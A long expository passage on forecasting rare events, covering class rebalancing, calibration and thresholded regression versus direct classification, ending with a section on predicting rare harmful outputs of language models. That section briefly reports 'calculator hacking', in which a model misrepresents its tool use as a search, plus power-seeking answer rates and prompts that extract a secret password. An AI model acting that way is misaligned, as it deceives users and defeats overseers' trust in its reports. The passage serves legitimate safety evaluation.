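If the first spike had a wind speed of 18 metres per second and a temperature of 2 degrees, the second had 22 and 6, and λ is 0.25, the synthetic spike has a wind speed of 19 and a temperature of 3. This assumes that conditions between those of two spikes would also have produced a spike. Andersen and colleagues warn that interpolation can create patients who could not exist, for example when a predictor is categorical.

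SMOTE is popular. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 34,000 works cite the 2002 paper that introduced it, half of them outside computer science. But neither SMOTE nor any other rebalancing method adds new observations of spikes.

### What a weight does to the probability

Consider all the occasions with the same predictors, and let P be the share of them that are spikes. After weighting, the spikes count as wP and the quiet occasions as 1 − P. A model that fits the weighted data well therefore reports

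Q = wP / (wP + 1 − P).

The reported odds, Q/(1 − Q), are w times the true odds. With w = 99, the distortion is large:

| True risk | Reported risk |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 92% |

Dividing the odds by w recovers the true risk:

P = Q / (Q + w(1 − Q)).

The same formula works for undersampling if w is 1 divided by the share of quiet cases kept.

Balancing the classes should raise the log odds by ln 99, or 4.6, for a 1% event and by ln 9, or 2.2, for a 10% event. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations agree closely, with typical errors of at least 4.5 and 2.1. Weights this large also occur in practice. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a suicide model trained with weights of 124 to 1. In a model that otherwise fits well, such weights would turn a true risk of 0.5% into a predicted risk of 38%.

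The reported probability exceeds 50% exactly when wP > 1 − P, or equivalently when the true risk P exceeds 1/(1 + w). With w = 99, that threshold is 1%, so weighting the spikes by 99 and leaving the cut-off at 50% produces the same alarms as leaving the data unweighted and setting the cut-off at 1%. By the cost rule, people who balance their classes by default are then treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

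Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also showed the equivalence on real data from 3,369 women with an ovarian or nearby tumour, 20% of whom had cancer. At a cut-off of 50%, the ordinary model caught 31% of the cancers in the test data. Lowering its cut-off to 19%, the share of cancers in the training data, worked about as well as rebalancing. With either method, the models caught 69 to 75% of the cancers and gave false alarms for 22 to 26% of the women without cancer. But the rebalanced models' probabilities were less useful to doctors. Referring every woman whose predicted risk was above 30% would have been worse than referring nobody, given how that cut-off weighs missed cancers against unnecessary referrals.

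### Whether rebalancing improves the ranking

Multiplying all the odds by the same number leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, so in theory weights can't improve the AUC of a well-fitted model. But if a model is too simple to fit the data well, weights make it fit better where spikes are common and worse elsewhere. This could improve or worsen the ranking, so the effect has to be tested by experiment.

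Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated 24 scenarios 2,000 times each and found that rebalancing never raised the median AUC of logistic regression. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) got mixed results with more flexible models in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. When 2% of cases had the event, every rebalancing method they tried improved how well support vector machines and random forests ranked cases by risk, but worsened the ranking from XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. The rebalanced models mostly overestimated the risk. Even after Carriero and colleagues shifted each model's log odds to make its average forecast correct, rebalancing improved calibration in only a few cases.

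Andersen and colleagues tried the same remedies on ten clinical datasets covering about 606,000 patients. The median change in AUC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method, while the Brier score got worse by 0.03 to 0.08. In their data on undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of people, undersampling left the AUC of XGBoost at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. That is worse than the 0.038 it would have scored by predicting a 4% risk for everyone.

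The most favourable recent result for SMOTE comes from Liu's experiments with random forests and gradient boosting on five datasets. SMOTE raised the average AUC from 0.850 to 0.867 and worsened calibration only slightly, with the average gap between stated and observed frequencies growing from 0.052 to 0.061. Recalibrating on held-out data cut the gap to 0.021, but it used up part of the training data, and the AUC fell back to 0.848. Liu did not recalibrate the models trained without SMOTE, so the experiment can't show that SMOTE was useful. Events were also not rare in four of the five datasets, where they made up 24 to 35% of the cases.

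Class weights also did little harm to calibration in Liu's experiments. This seems consistent with the formula, because events were common enough that balancing needed a weight of only 2 or 3. Liu's random forests also split the data until each final group contained only spikes or only quiet cases, and no weight can change the share of spikes in such a group.

The correction formula can also work poorly with random forests. In *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) forecast wildfires in part of Alberta, where 0.06% of the training cases had a fire. They undersampled the quiet cases, trained random forests and applied the formula. The predicted total number of fires varied by more than 40%, depending on how many quiet cases they kept and on a technical setting of the forest that should not have mattered. The formula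 is very steep near 1, so it turns small errors by the forest into large ones. In a simulation that kept 3% of the quiet cases, it turned a forecast of 98% into 65%, and one of 95% into 37%. Phelps and colleagues recommend learning the correction from data instead. This is also the better choice after SMOTE, which changes what the spikes look like as well as how common they are.

By contrast, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* that this kind of correction generally improved calibration and left the AUC unchanged, for both logistic regression and tree-based models. A forecaster who has to undersample should therefore apply the formula, then check the result on data with the original share of spikes.

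Enthusiasm for new versions of SMOTE is based largely on tests by their inventors. In the papers that Intharah and colleagues audited, the proposed method beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies found that the gains shrink with strong models and well-chosen cut-offs. Intharah and colleagues conclude that any new version should have to beat class weights and a tuned cut-off.

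### The same problem in regression

Common values, such as calm hours at Halifax, dominate a regression's training even though it has no classes to balance. To counter this, forecasters can give cases with high outcomes more weight, duplicate them, or use a version of SMOTE that gives each synthetic case an outcome between those of the two real cases it was made from.

The effect on a forecast of the mean follows from the formula for Q. Let m₁ be the average outcome on occasions with a spike and m₀ the average on the others, for given predictors. An ordinary regression predicts (1 − P)m₀ + Pm₁. If spikes have weight w, it predicts

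(1 − Q)m₀ + Qm₁.

Giving spikes more weight in training can help a lot when they have a different cause from ordinary rises. At the river gauge below the reservoir, an unweighted regression wrongly ranks a day with a full reservoir below a rainy one. With a weight of 99 on spikes, it ranks them correctly, predicting a rise of about 40 centimetres for the full reservoir and 6 for the rainy day.

But the 40 centimetres mixes a level with an exaggerated probability, so it is not a forecast of the river level, which will probably not rise at all. It also depends heavily on the number of gate openings in the record. With 15 openings instead of 20, the prediction would have been about 36 centimetres, and with 25 it would have been about 43. Weighting makes the regression behave more like a classifier, and the forecaster loses some of the advantage of learning from quiet days. A two-part model or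 a direct classifier would give the 2% risk without distorting the level.

### Accuracy, AUC and precision

Rarity also makes scores misleading. Intharah and colleagues recall that a decision tree for the mammography data that motivated SMOTE was, like Finley's tornado forecasts, less accurate than never raising an alarm. This accuracy paradox arises because an extra alarm improves accuracy only if the chance of the event is above 50%, and for many rare events the chance never gets that high.

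The AUC avoids this, but it ignores calibration and averages over all cut-offs, including ones that would produce far more alarms than anyone could handle. On the intensive-care data, undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, the one clear improvement that Andersen and colleagues found. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over different hit rates, fell from 0.22 to 0.19. This area depends more on the highest-ranked cases, where most alarms come from, so undersampling may well have made the model worse at raising alarms.

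Precision has a different weakness, because it depends on the base rate p as well as on the forecaster. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate,

precision = Hp / (Hp + F(1 − p)).

The forecaster with 30 alarms in 1,000 days had a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. With those rates fixed, precision changes as follows:

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 23% |
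| 10% | 77% |
| 50% | 97% |

The last row shows the scores a researcher would report after balancing the test data as well as the training data. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of studies applying SMOTE resample the whole dataset before splitting it. The test sets in those studies contain synthetic spikes, some interpolated from spikes in the training set, which inflates the scores further.

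A change in the real base rate also affects the probabilities. Flores and colleagues describe a correction for cases where events become more or less common but otherwise look the same. The forecaster multiplies the forecast odds by the new base-rate odds divided by the old. If the base rate doubles from 1% to 2%, a forecast of 10% should become 18%.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasters after a disaster by who saw it coming favours anyone who always predicts disaster, because it scores them only on the days when a spike happened. Over the same 1,000 days, someone who says 100% every day gets a perfect Brier score of 0 on the 10 spike days. The calibrated forecaster, who says 23.3% on alarm days and 0.31% on the rest, scores a much worse 0.71 on the spike days. Over all 1,000 days, the alarmist scores 0.99 and the calibrated forecaster 0.0084.

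Lerch and colleagues (2017) named this the forecaster's dilemma, in which honest forecasts lose to exaggerated ones if the audience looks only at extreme outcomes. Forecasts of a quantity have the same problem. In the bell-curve example used to compare alarm cut-offs, the forecaster always knows the exact mean, but on days when the outcome passes its 99th percentile, that mean is too low by 1.33 standard deviations on average. Adding 1.33 standard deviations to every forecast would remove this error, but it would make the forecasts for the other days much too high on average.

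The solution is either to select days by what the forecaster knew beforehand, for example all days with a stated risk above 10%, or to score every day but only on the forecast of whether the event threshold will be crossed, using the Brier score. Lerch and colleagues discuss weighted scores for whole distributions that also emphasize extreme values but still favour honest forecasts.

### How much twenty events can show

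A good score may still be luck if the test data contain few spikes. Suppose a forecaster catches 16 of 20 spikes, a hit rate of 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, whether those 20 spikes came from 2,000 days or 200,000. Extra quiet days make the estimate of the false-alarm rate more precise, but not the estimate of the hit rate. Narrowing the hit rate's interval to about 5 percentage points on either side would take roughly 250 spikes, or 25,000 independent days at a base rate of 1%.

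Comparing two methods on the same spikes is more efficient, since only the spikes on which they disagree count. Suppose a regression catches 16 of the 20 spikes and a classifier catches 13, with four caught only by the regression and one only by the classifier. Two equally good methods would split five disagreements at least this unevenly 37.5% of the time. To reach conventional significance, one method would have to catch at least six spikes that the other missed, and miss none that the other caught.

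Spikes that come in clusters carry less information than the same number of separate spikes. Twenty dangerous hours from four storms are closer to four events than to twenty, because a method that misses the first hour of a storm will probably miss the next. Forecasters can allow for this by resampling whole storms when they calculate the interval, but with only four storms the interval would be unreliable. Reshuffling the training and test data doesn't help either. Liu repeated each test with ten random splits, but the yeast dataset still had only 34 events.

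## What head-to-head comparisons on real data found

A fair comparison gives both methods the same predictors, learning algorithm and test cases, so that they differ only in whether the model trains on the measured outcome or on a yes/no label. Few comparisons on real data do this. The fairest is Baggio and Muzy's test on French weather records, in which thresholding a regression did better than direct classification. Thresholding also did better in most of Cerqueira and Torgo's tests on waves at Halifax. Tests on share trading found no clear difference, and classification did better in earlier tests on data with no time order.

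### Wind and rain in southeastern France

Baggio and Muzy used records from 2016 to 2018 for 278 wind stations and 268 rain stations. Their network forecast each of the next six hours at a station from the latest seven hourly readings there and at its ten nearest neighbours, plus the output of two weather models. They set the event thresholds separately for each station so that events had the same base rate everywhere. The highest thresholds were exceeded in only about 0.2% of hours.

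The distributional network did better than the classifier on all their measures, for both wind and rain. The table gives the results for two base rates, six hours ahead. The last column is the logarithmic score of someone who states the base rate every time. (Lower logarithmic scores are better.)

| | AUC, distribution | AUC, classifier | Log score, distribution | Log score, classifier | Log score, base rate |
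|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, 5% | 0.943 | 0.934 | 0.111 | 0.129 | 0.199 |
| Wind, 0.5% | 0.969 | 0.955 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Rain, 4% | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.093 | 0.104 | 0.168 |
| Rain, 0.4% | 0.941 | 0.872 | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.026 |

The difference was largest for the rarer rainfall. The classifier ranked a random hour of heavy rain below a random hour without it 13% of the time, compared with 6% for the distributional model. One hour ahead, the gap was much smaller, at 4.6% and 2.8% (AUCs of 0.954 and 0.972).

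For the rarer rainfall, the classifier's logarithmic score was worse than that of a constant forecast of 0.4%, so its probabilities were worse than no forecast if taken at face value, though it could still rank the hours fairly well. Its Brier skill score six hours ahead was also negative at the highest rain thresholds, while the distributional model's stayed positive.

This makes the size of the gap hard to interpret. A classifier can always match the constant forecast by ignoring its predictors, so a shortage of spikes alone doesn't have to make it do worse. The network had about 270,000 weights. For the 0.4% threshold, it trained on about 13,600 spikes at each lead time, but these came from at most 930 or so days, and neighbouring stations must often have recorded the same storm. Baggio and Muzy noticed that their rainfall networks began to overfit after a few passes through the data.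 They used standard training settings for both methods and did not search for better ones. A smaller classifier, or one with tighter limits on its weights, might have narrowed the gap.

Baggio and Muzy's testing also had weaknesses. They randomly assigned whole days, 85% to training, 10% to validation and 5% to testing. They used the validation data to decide when to stop training, so scores on those days are probably a little too good. Even so, they pooled the validation and test data to calculate the scores, and validation cases made up almost two-thirds of the total. They say the test data alone gave noisier scores but the same ranking of the two models. Because the split was random, a test day could also fall between two training days in the same spell of bad weather. Neither choice clearly favours one route, but the results may overstate how well both routes would do in a new year. The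 scores in the table also have no margins of error.

For wind, the distributional model's Peirce score rose with the threshold, as the theory predicts. For rain, it stayed at about 0.85 one hour ahead and 0.75 six hours ahead, and the gap between the two models widened because the classifier got worse. The rain results therefore support the claim that labels become less useful as events become rarer, but not the claim that rarer events are easier to tell apart from ordinary ones.

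Baggio and Muzy cite five comparisons in weather forecasting, published between 2007 and 2023. They say the results depend on context, and that the two routes sometimes differ more for rare or extreme events.

### Waves at Halifax

Cerqueira and Torgo had 125,890 hourly readings from their buoy. In each of ten rounds, they trained the models on half the record and tested them on the next fifth. Half the record contains about 630 hours above the 99th percentile, and fewer remained after they excluded hours when the waves were already that high.

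For direct classification, they used logistic regression, a random forest, and a random forest with SMOTE. For the indirect route, they predicted heights with a random forest, a neural network, the lasso (a linear regression that shrinks its weights towards zero), and an ensemble of 25 varied models. They turned each predicted height into a probability with the same Weibull distribution.

The neural network had the highest average AUC over the 24 lead times, followed by the random forest regression and the ensemble. All three beat every classifier. The neural network also outperformed each classifier in a statistical test that counted differences within 1% as ties.

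This result reflects the predicted wave heights, not the probabilities, because converting the heights to probabilities with a fixed Weibull curve barely changes their ranking. Cerqueira and Torgo said they would also use the logarithmic score, which does depend on the probabilities, but they reported only the AUC. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether a harbour master could rely on a forecast of 20%.

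It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from thresholding a regression and how much from the choice of model. The winning model was a neural network regression, and no neural network classifier was tested. Cerqueira and Torgo used only random forests for both regression and classification, and the regression version won. But the lasso did worse than all three classifiers, including logistic regression, which is also a linear method. This is probably because a straight line fitted to every hour mostly fits the calm ones. The lasso was also the least accurate of the four regressions at predicting wave height, so training on measured heights was not enough to make up for using the wrong objective.

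Cerqueira and Torgo also counted how many members of an ensemble predicted a wave above the event threshold. This worked about as well as classification for the random forest, but it gave the worst AUC of all for the ensemble of 25 models. They suggest that weak models make a better ensemble for this purpose than strong ones. Ties may explain the result more simply. Good point forecasts stay close to the expected value, so all 25 may fall below the 3.17-metre threshold even when the danger is high. If 40% of spike hours get at least one vote and almost no quiet hours do, the other 60% of spike hours tie with the quiet ones at zero, which limits the AUC to about 0.70. Individual trees in a random forest vary more, so fewer hours tie.

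The ten rounds provide less evidence than ten separate tests would. Every test period lay in the second half of the record, so each hour in that half was tested in four rounds on average. The statistical test allows for correlated results, but it can't show whether the methods would rank the same way at another buoy.

### Share trading

An earlier comparison by Baía and Torgo (2017), *A comparative study of approaches to forecast the correct trading actions*, was less favourable to regression. It used between 7 and 30 years of daily closing prices for 12 companies. The correct action was to buy if the price rose by more than 2% the next day, to sell if it fell by more than 2%, and otherwise to hold. The classifiers predicted the action directly, while the regressions predicted the price change, which the 2% rule then converted into an action.

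Baía and Torgo tested 228 classification variants and 194 regression variants, using recent price changes and common trading indicators as predictors. The classification variants were 76 models, each in a plain version, a version with SMOTE and a version that accounted for some mistakes being worse than others. The regression variants were 97 models, each with and without SMOTE. Baía and Torgo charged 2% for each trade and measured the total return and the Sharpe ratio, which compares the return with how much it fluctuates.

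For each company, Baía and Torgo compared the best variant from each route. On total return, each route was significantly better at one company. Classification was ahead at six of the others and regression at four, but not significantly. Classification did somewhat better on the Sharpe ratio. They then took the five variants from each route with the best average rank over all 12 companies and found no significant differences among them. A classifier that used the cost information ranked first on both measures.

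Choosing the best of about 200 variants creates a serious risk that the winner was just lucky. At one company, the best return was over 60% but the best Sharpe ratio was very low, and Baía and Torgo attributed the return to chance. A lucky result at one company has less effect on the comparison of average ranks, but with only 12 companies, that comparison could easily miss a real difference.

A larger problem is that the regression had to predict an average change of more than 2% before it could recommend buying. Suppose a share's daily changes have a standard deviation of 2% and the predictors explain 5% of their variance, which would be very good for daily returns. The expected changes then have a standard deviation of only 0.45%, so an expected rise of 2% is almost 4.5 standard deviations above average. A regression that predicted the mean perfectly would almost never recommend buying.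 A perfect classifier that selected the most probable action would almost never recommend it either, because holding would nearly always be the most probable. Since the two would give almost identical recommendations, differences between real models may mostly reflect noise.

Volatility is often easier to forecast than the direction of a price change, but forecasting it helps less in trading than it would with waves. A forecaster who knows that tomorrow will be volatile can expect a large price move but still doesn't know whether to buy or sell.

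The results for SMOTE show what happens when the cut-off is too low. With SMOTE, every type of model caught a larger share of the buying and selling opportunities, but almost all of them became less precise. The best classifiers trained with SMOTE earned significantly less than the best ones trained without it, in several cases by a wide margin. Baía and Torgo got similar results with a version of SMOTE for regression.

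Including the costs of mistakes in the classifiers made no significant difference to returns. In the example for Apple shares, a correct recommendation to buy was worth 0.33, a wrong one cost 0.33, and a missed opportunity cost 0.17. Leaving aside the chance of a large fall, the cost rule gives a cut-off of 0.33/(0.33 + 0.33 + 0.17), or 40%. This is close to a classifier's default cut-off between buying and holding, so large changes were unlikely.

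Baía and Torgo also describe an earlier study by Baía, from 2015, whose tasks came from several fields and had no time order. Classification won more often in that study, with or without an extensive search for the best model settings. Regression was more competitive only when there were many possible decisions and worse mistakes counted more heavily. Baía and Torgo suggest that the time order or the rarity of the important decisions might explain why the trading results differed, but they tested neither explanation.

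### Blood glucose, solar flares and electricity prices

Studies in other fields give less direct evidence because they either test only one route or change the learning algorithm along with the route. For example, *Comparative Analysis of Predictive Interstitial Glucose Level Classification Models* compares ARIMA, a standard method for forecasting a series from its own past, with logistic regression and a neural network. ARIMA was worse at predicting dangerously low and high blood glucose, 15 minutes and an hour ahead. The cause could be the indirect route or a weaker forecasting model.

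Deng, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep transfer learning and data augmentation improve glucose levels prediction*, trained both classifiers and regressions on data from 40 people with type 2 diabetes, but did not compare them on equal terms. Their regression results do show the drawback of applying the event threshold to a point forecast. They counted glucose below 80 mg/dL as low. Twenty minutes ahead, the regression caught about 77% of low readings, and about 75% of its alarms were correct. At longer lead times, it caught fewer low readings, but a larger share of its alarms were correct. This is expected of a forecast of the average, which moves closer to normal as the future becomes less certain. Fewer forecasts fall below 80, and those that do are the clearest cases.

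Deng and colleagues dealt with this by adding synthetic low readings to the training data. This raised the hit rate to between 80% and 96%, depending on the method, but also raised the share of alarms that were false. They might have achieved much the same result by triggering the alarm at a predicted level somewhat above 80.

The training objective also mattered. Deng and colleagues got the best balance between misses and false alarms by minimizing relative error. An error of 10 mg/dL is 14% of a reading of 70 but 5% of a reading of 200, so this objective gives more weight to errors at low glucose without changing the data.

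Solar flare forecasters have tried adjusting the threshold instead. *UFCORIN* (2015) describes a system that predicts the Sun's highest X-ray flux over a coming period, such as 24 hours, and forecasts a flare if the prediction exceeds a threshold. Its developers tuned the threshold because regression tended to favour the most frequent, weaker events, and they found this hard to correct within the regression itself.

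Other solar researchers have used direct classification successfully. *Solar flare forecasting from magnetic feature properties* (2018) reports a Peirce score of 0.84 for logistic regression with three predictors. About 5% of the 330,000 training cases produced a flare, but training on all of them was no better than training on samples of 200 flares and 200 quiet cases. Deep neural networks did not improve the results either. Many of the quiet cases were easy, because small magnetic regions without sunspots never flared. On the harder cases the score fell to 0.67, and more complicated models still did not help. The labels apparently did not limit performance. These scores can't be compared with those of a regression tested on other data, and *Advances and Challenges in Solar Flare Prediction* (2025), a review, notes that flare studies are hard to compare fairly.

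Simple classifiers also did well in *Trading Electrons* (2026), a study of large gaps between day-ahead and real-time electricity prices in New York, New England and Texas. Some random forests, boosted trees and neural networks fitted the training data slightly better than logistic regression, but none consistently earned more on new data. The flexible models tended to overfit the few spikes and gave unstable probabilities. Baggio and Muzy's classifier may have had the same problems, which is another reason to test a simpler one in that comparison.

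Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, tested whether features that a language model extracted from market notices improved forecasts. They used direct classification throughout and fixed their analysis before opening the test data, which covered 64 days in five regions of Australia. The test included 30,720 forecasts for each lead time, but only five price spikes began during the 64 days, on three separate days, and the result was inconclusive. The base rate for spikes within the next 24 hours had also fallen from 14% in the development data to 1.6% in the test data. With so few spikes, a comparison of thresholded regression and direct classification on the same data would have been just as inconclusive, despite the large number of forecasts.

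### What could explain the disagreement

| Comparison | Same learning algorithm | Output of the indirect route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| French wind and rain | Yes | Full distribution | Indirect |
| Halifax waves | Only for random forests | Point forecast, scored by ranking | Indirect, except for the lasso |
| Share trading | For most methods | Point forecast with a fixed 2% line | No significant difference |

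Rarity is the best-supported explanation, because Baggio and Muzy varied it while keeping the data and network the same. As the event became ten times rarer, the difference in AUC for forecasts six hours ahead grew from 0.009 to 0.014 for wind and from 0.008 to 0.069 for rain. Rarity might also explain why classification did better in Baía's earlier study, since labels for common events lose much less information. It is less clear how rare the trading signals were. If a share's daily changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, moves of more than 2% happen on about 5% of days, but if the standard deviation is 2%, they happen on about 32%.

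The number of spikes alone does not explain the results. In France, the classifier did worse than the thresholded regression despite having thousands of positive labels, while 200 flares were enough for a good solar classifier. The French network was far more complicated than a logistic regression with three predictors, and its spikes came in clusters. How many spikes a classifier needs therefore depends on how hard the pattern is to learn and how many separate events the spikes represent. None of the comparisons in the table tested both methods on training sets of different sizes, so they don't show how many spikes classification would need to match regression.

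These comparisons hardly tested whether knowing the right distribution matters, though it seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Baggio and Muzy tried three distributions for rain, all of them plausible. The AUC at Halifax barely depended on the distribution, and the trading regressions did not use one.

A better explanation for the trading result is how forecasters used the regression's output. Baggio and Muzy calculated probabilities and could set the alarm cut-off separately. Cerqueira and Torgo used the AUC, which measures performance across all cut-offs. Baía and Torgo counted a regression's prediction as a trade signal only when it passed the same 2% cut-off that defined the event. Their result is therefore evidence about fixed cut-offs for point forecasts, and little evidence about distributional forecasts. To separate the effect of the fixed cut-off from that of regression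 itself, one could repeat the trading comparison with regressions that output a probability for each action, and give both routes the same costs.

The comparisons provide the least evidence about spikes with a separate cause, such as those from gate openings at the river gauge. Electricity prices would be a good test case. A broad review, *Forecasting* (2020), says that very high prices usually come with high demand and little renewable power, and sometimes with the sudden failure of a power plant. Researchers often model spikes and normal prices separately. For example, *A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices* (2023) replaces each spike with the most recent ordinary price before fitting the model. A regression trained that way has no spikes to learn from, so it could not fairly represent the indirect route. A fair test would keep the spikes in the data and include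 a two-part model. Baggio and Muzy's rain model has two parts, but it could learn about heavy rain from many milder cases, which may not exist for a power plant failure.

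## Early warning of harmful outputs

The developers of a language model have three forecasting problems. Before release, they want to know how often the model will cause harm once millions of people use it. During use, they want to know whether a particular exchange is about to turn harmful. They also want advance warning when the overall rate of harm is about to jump. Each problem has both a quantity to forecast and a yes/no label, so developers can either threshold a regression or train a classifier directly.

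| Question | Quantity | Yes/no label |
|---|---|---|
| How often will the model cause harm after release? | The chance that each query produces a harmful output | Whether one sampled output was harmful |
| Will this exchange turn harmful? | A graded harm score, or the share of raters who object | Whether the score passed a limit, or the majority objected |
| Will the rate of harm spike next week? | Harmful outputs per 100,000 | Whether the rate passed a limit |

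### What counting can rule out

The simplest test before release is to sample outputs and count the harmful ones. If the true rate were 0.3%, 1,000 independent trials would still produce no harmful outputs 5% of the time, so finding none can't rule out 3,000 harmful outputs in a million. The developer would need about three million trials without a harmful output to rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence.

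In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) forecast how often a new model would misbehave by counting cases in a large amount of data. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind was the forecast. This is the simplest form of the direct approach, since it uses only yes/no labels.

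Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this 21-fold error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

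Developers often test on prompts that made earlier models misbehave, which finds failures but is less useful for estimating how common they are. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the simulation on the kinds of misbehaviour where they could. Among those whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time and the simulation 92%. Neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 produced any extremist content on the prompts, but in use the rate rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

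Even this much data can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 turns of real GPT-5.4 traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. Assuming that their audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, they could rule out only those occurring in more than about 0.003% of turns, or one in 35,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

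### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how close each query comes to producing a harmful output without waiting for one to occur. They use the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given query makes the model produce a specified behaviour. A query that produces a harmful output once in 10,000 tries is a near-miss, but someone who tried it only once would almost certainly see no harmful output and record a 0.

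The method has five steps:

1. Draw some test queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each one.
3. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability, pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

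The result, pₙ, is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries. The straight line is the exponential tail of the peaks-over-threshold method, with γ = 0, applied to the scores. It implies that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same fraction. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The fraction is then two-thirds, and the forecasts follow:

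| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The same line also gives the share of queries above any chosen elicitation probability and the chance of at least one harmful output when users send each query once. That chance is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all the queries, where p is each query's elicitation probability. It can be high even if every query is unlikely to produce a harmful output. With 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of 0.001%, it is 63%.

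Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance and tried them on several versions of Anthropic's Claude. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from far larger sets. For comparison, they also used the upper tail of a bell curve fitted to all the test scores to forecast the risk. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so 1 means a factor of 10 and 2 means a factor of 100.

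| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Yet 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. In absolute terms, the average error was below two percentage points, because most of the probabilities were tiny. The bell curve also underestimated the riskiest query, which is the more dangerous error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

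Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the line's error from 2.0 to 1.3 powers of ten but hardly reduced the bell curve's. Misspecification would produce this pattern, because most of the extra queries are ordinary and provide little information about the tail. Ordinary hours seem to have helped more in the French weather records, probably because Baggio and Muzy had predictors that showed when the whole distribution had shifted. Jones and colleagues had no such predictors, so their forecasts depended entirely on the shape of the far tail.

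Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute but misses harmful answers that are worded differently. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 outputs for each of 10,000 queries and looked for the keyword anywhere in the answer, though this is still only a rough sign of harm. The method's average error for the riskiest query was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for using the highest probability seen in testing. When no test query reached 50% but a later one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

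They also forecast how often Claude would choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions when given various system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. The line again did better on single questions, with an average error of 0.06 powers of ten, compared with 0.12 for the other method. When they combined answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

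The largest sets in these experiments were at most 1,000 times as large as the test sets. Using a test of 1,000 queries to forecast for a service that handles a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but checking it would take a billion queries.

If no test output is harmful, a classifier has nothing to learn from, but the elicitation probabilities still differ from one query to another.

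### Where the straight line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out why forecasts made with this method go wrong. If the true tail is straight, chance variation in which queries are the top ten usually makes the forecast too high on average. If the tail is curved, the forecast can be too high or too low. It can be far too low if the test set lacks a rare kind of query that people will send after release.

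This agrees with the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too high more often than too low. But Schwarzer and Niekum found the opposite when they used real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, although it extrapolated only from 250 prompts to 2,050. They chose that example to illustrate a large error, so the consistent direction across all eleven models is stronger evidence.

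In another experiment, a model was told to keep a password secret and then given prompts that tried to extract it. A particularly effective kind made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 usually contained none of them, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. As in the reservoir problem, the ordinary prompts contain no information about the rare kind, so fitting the line more carefully would not help.

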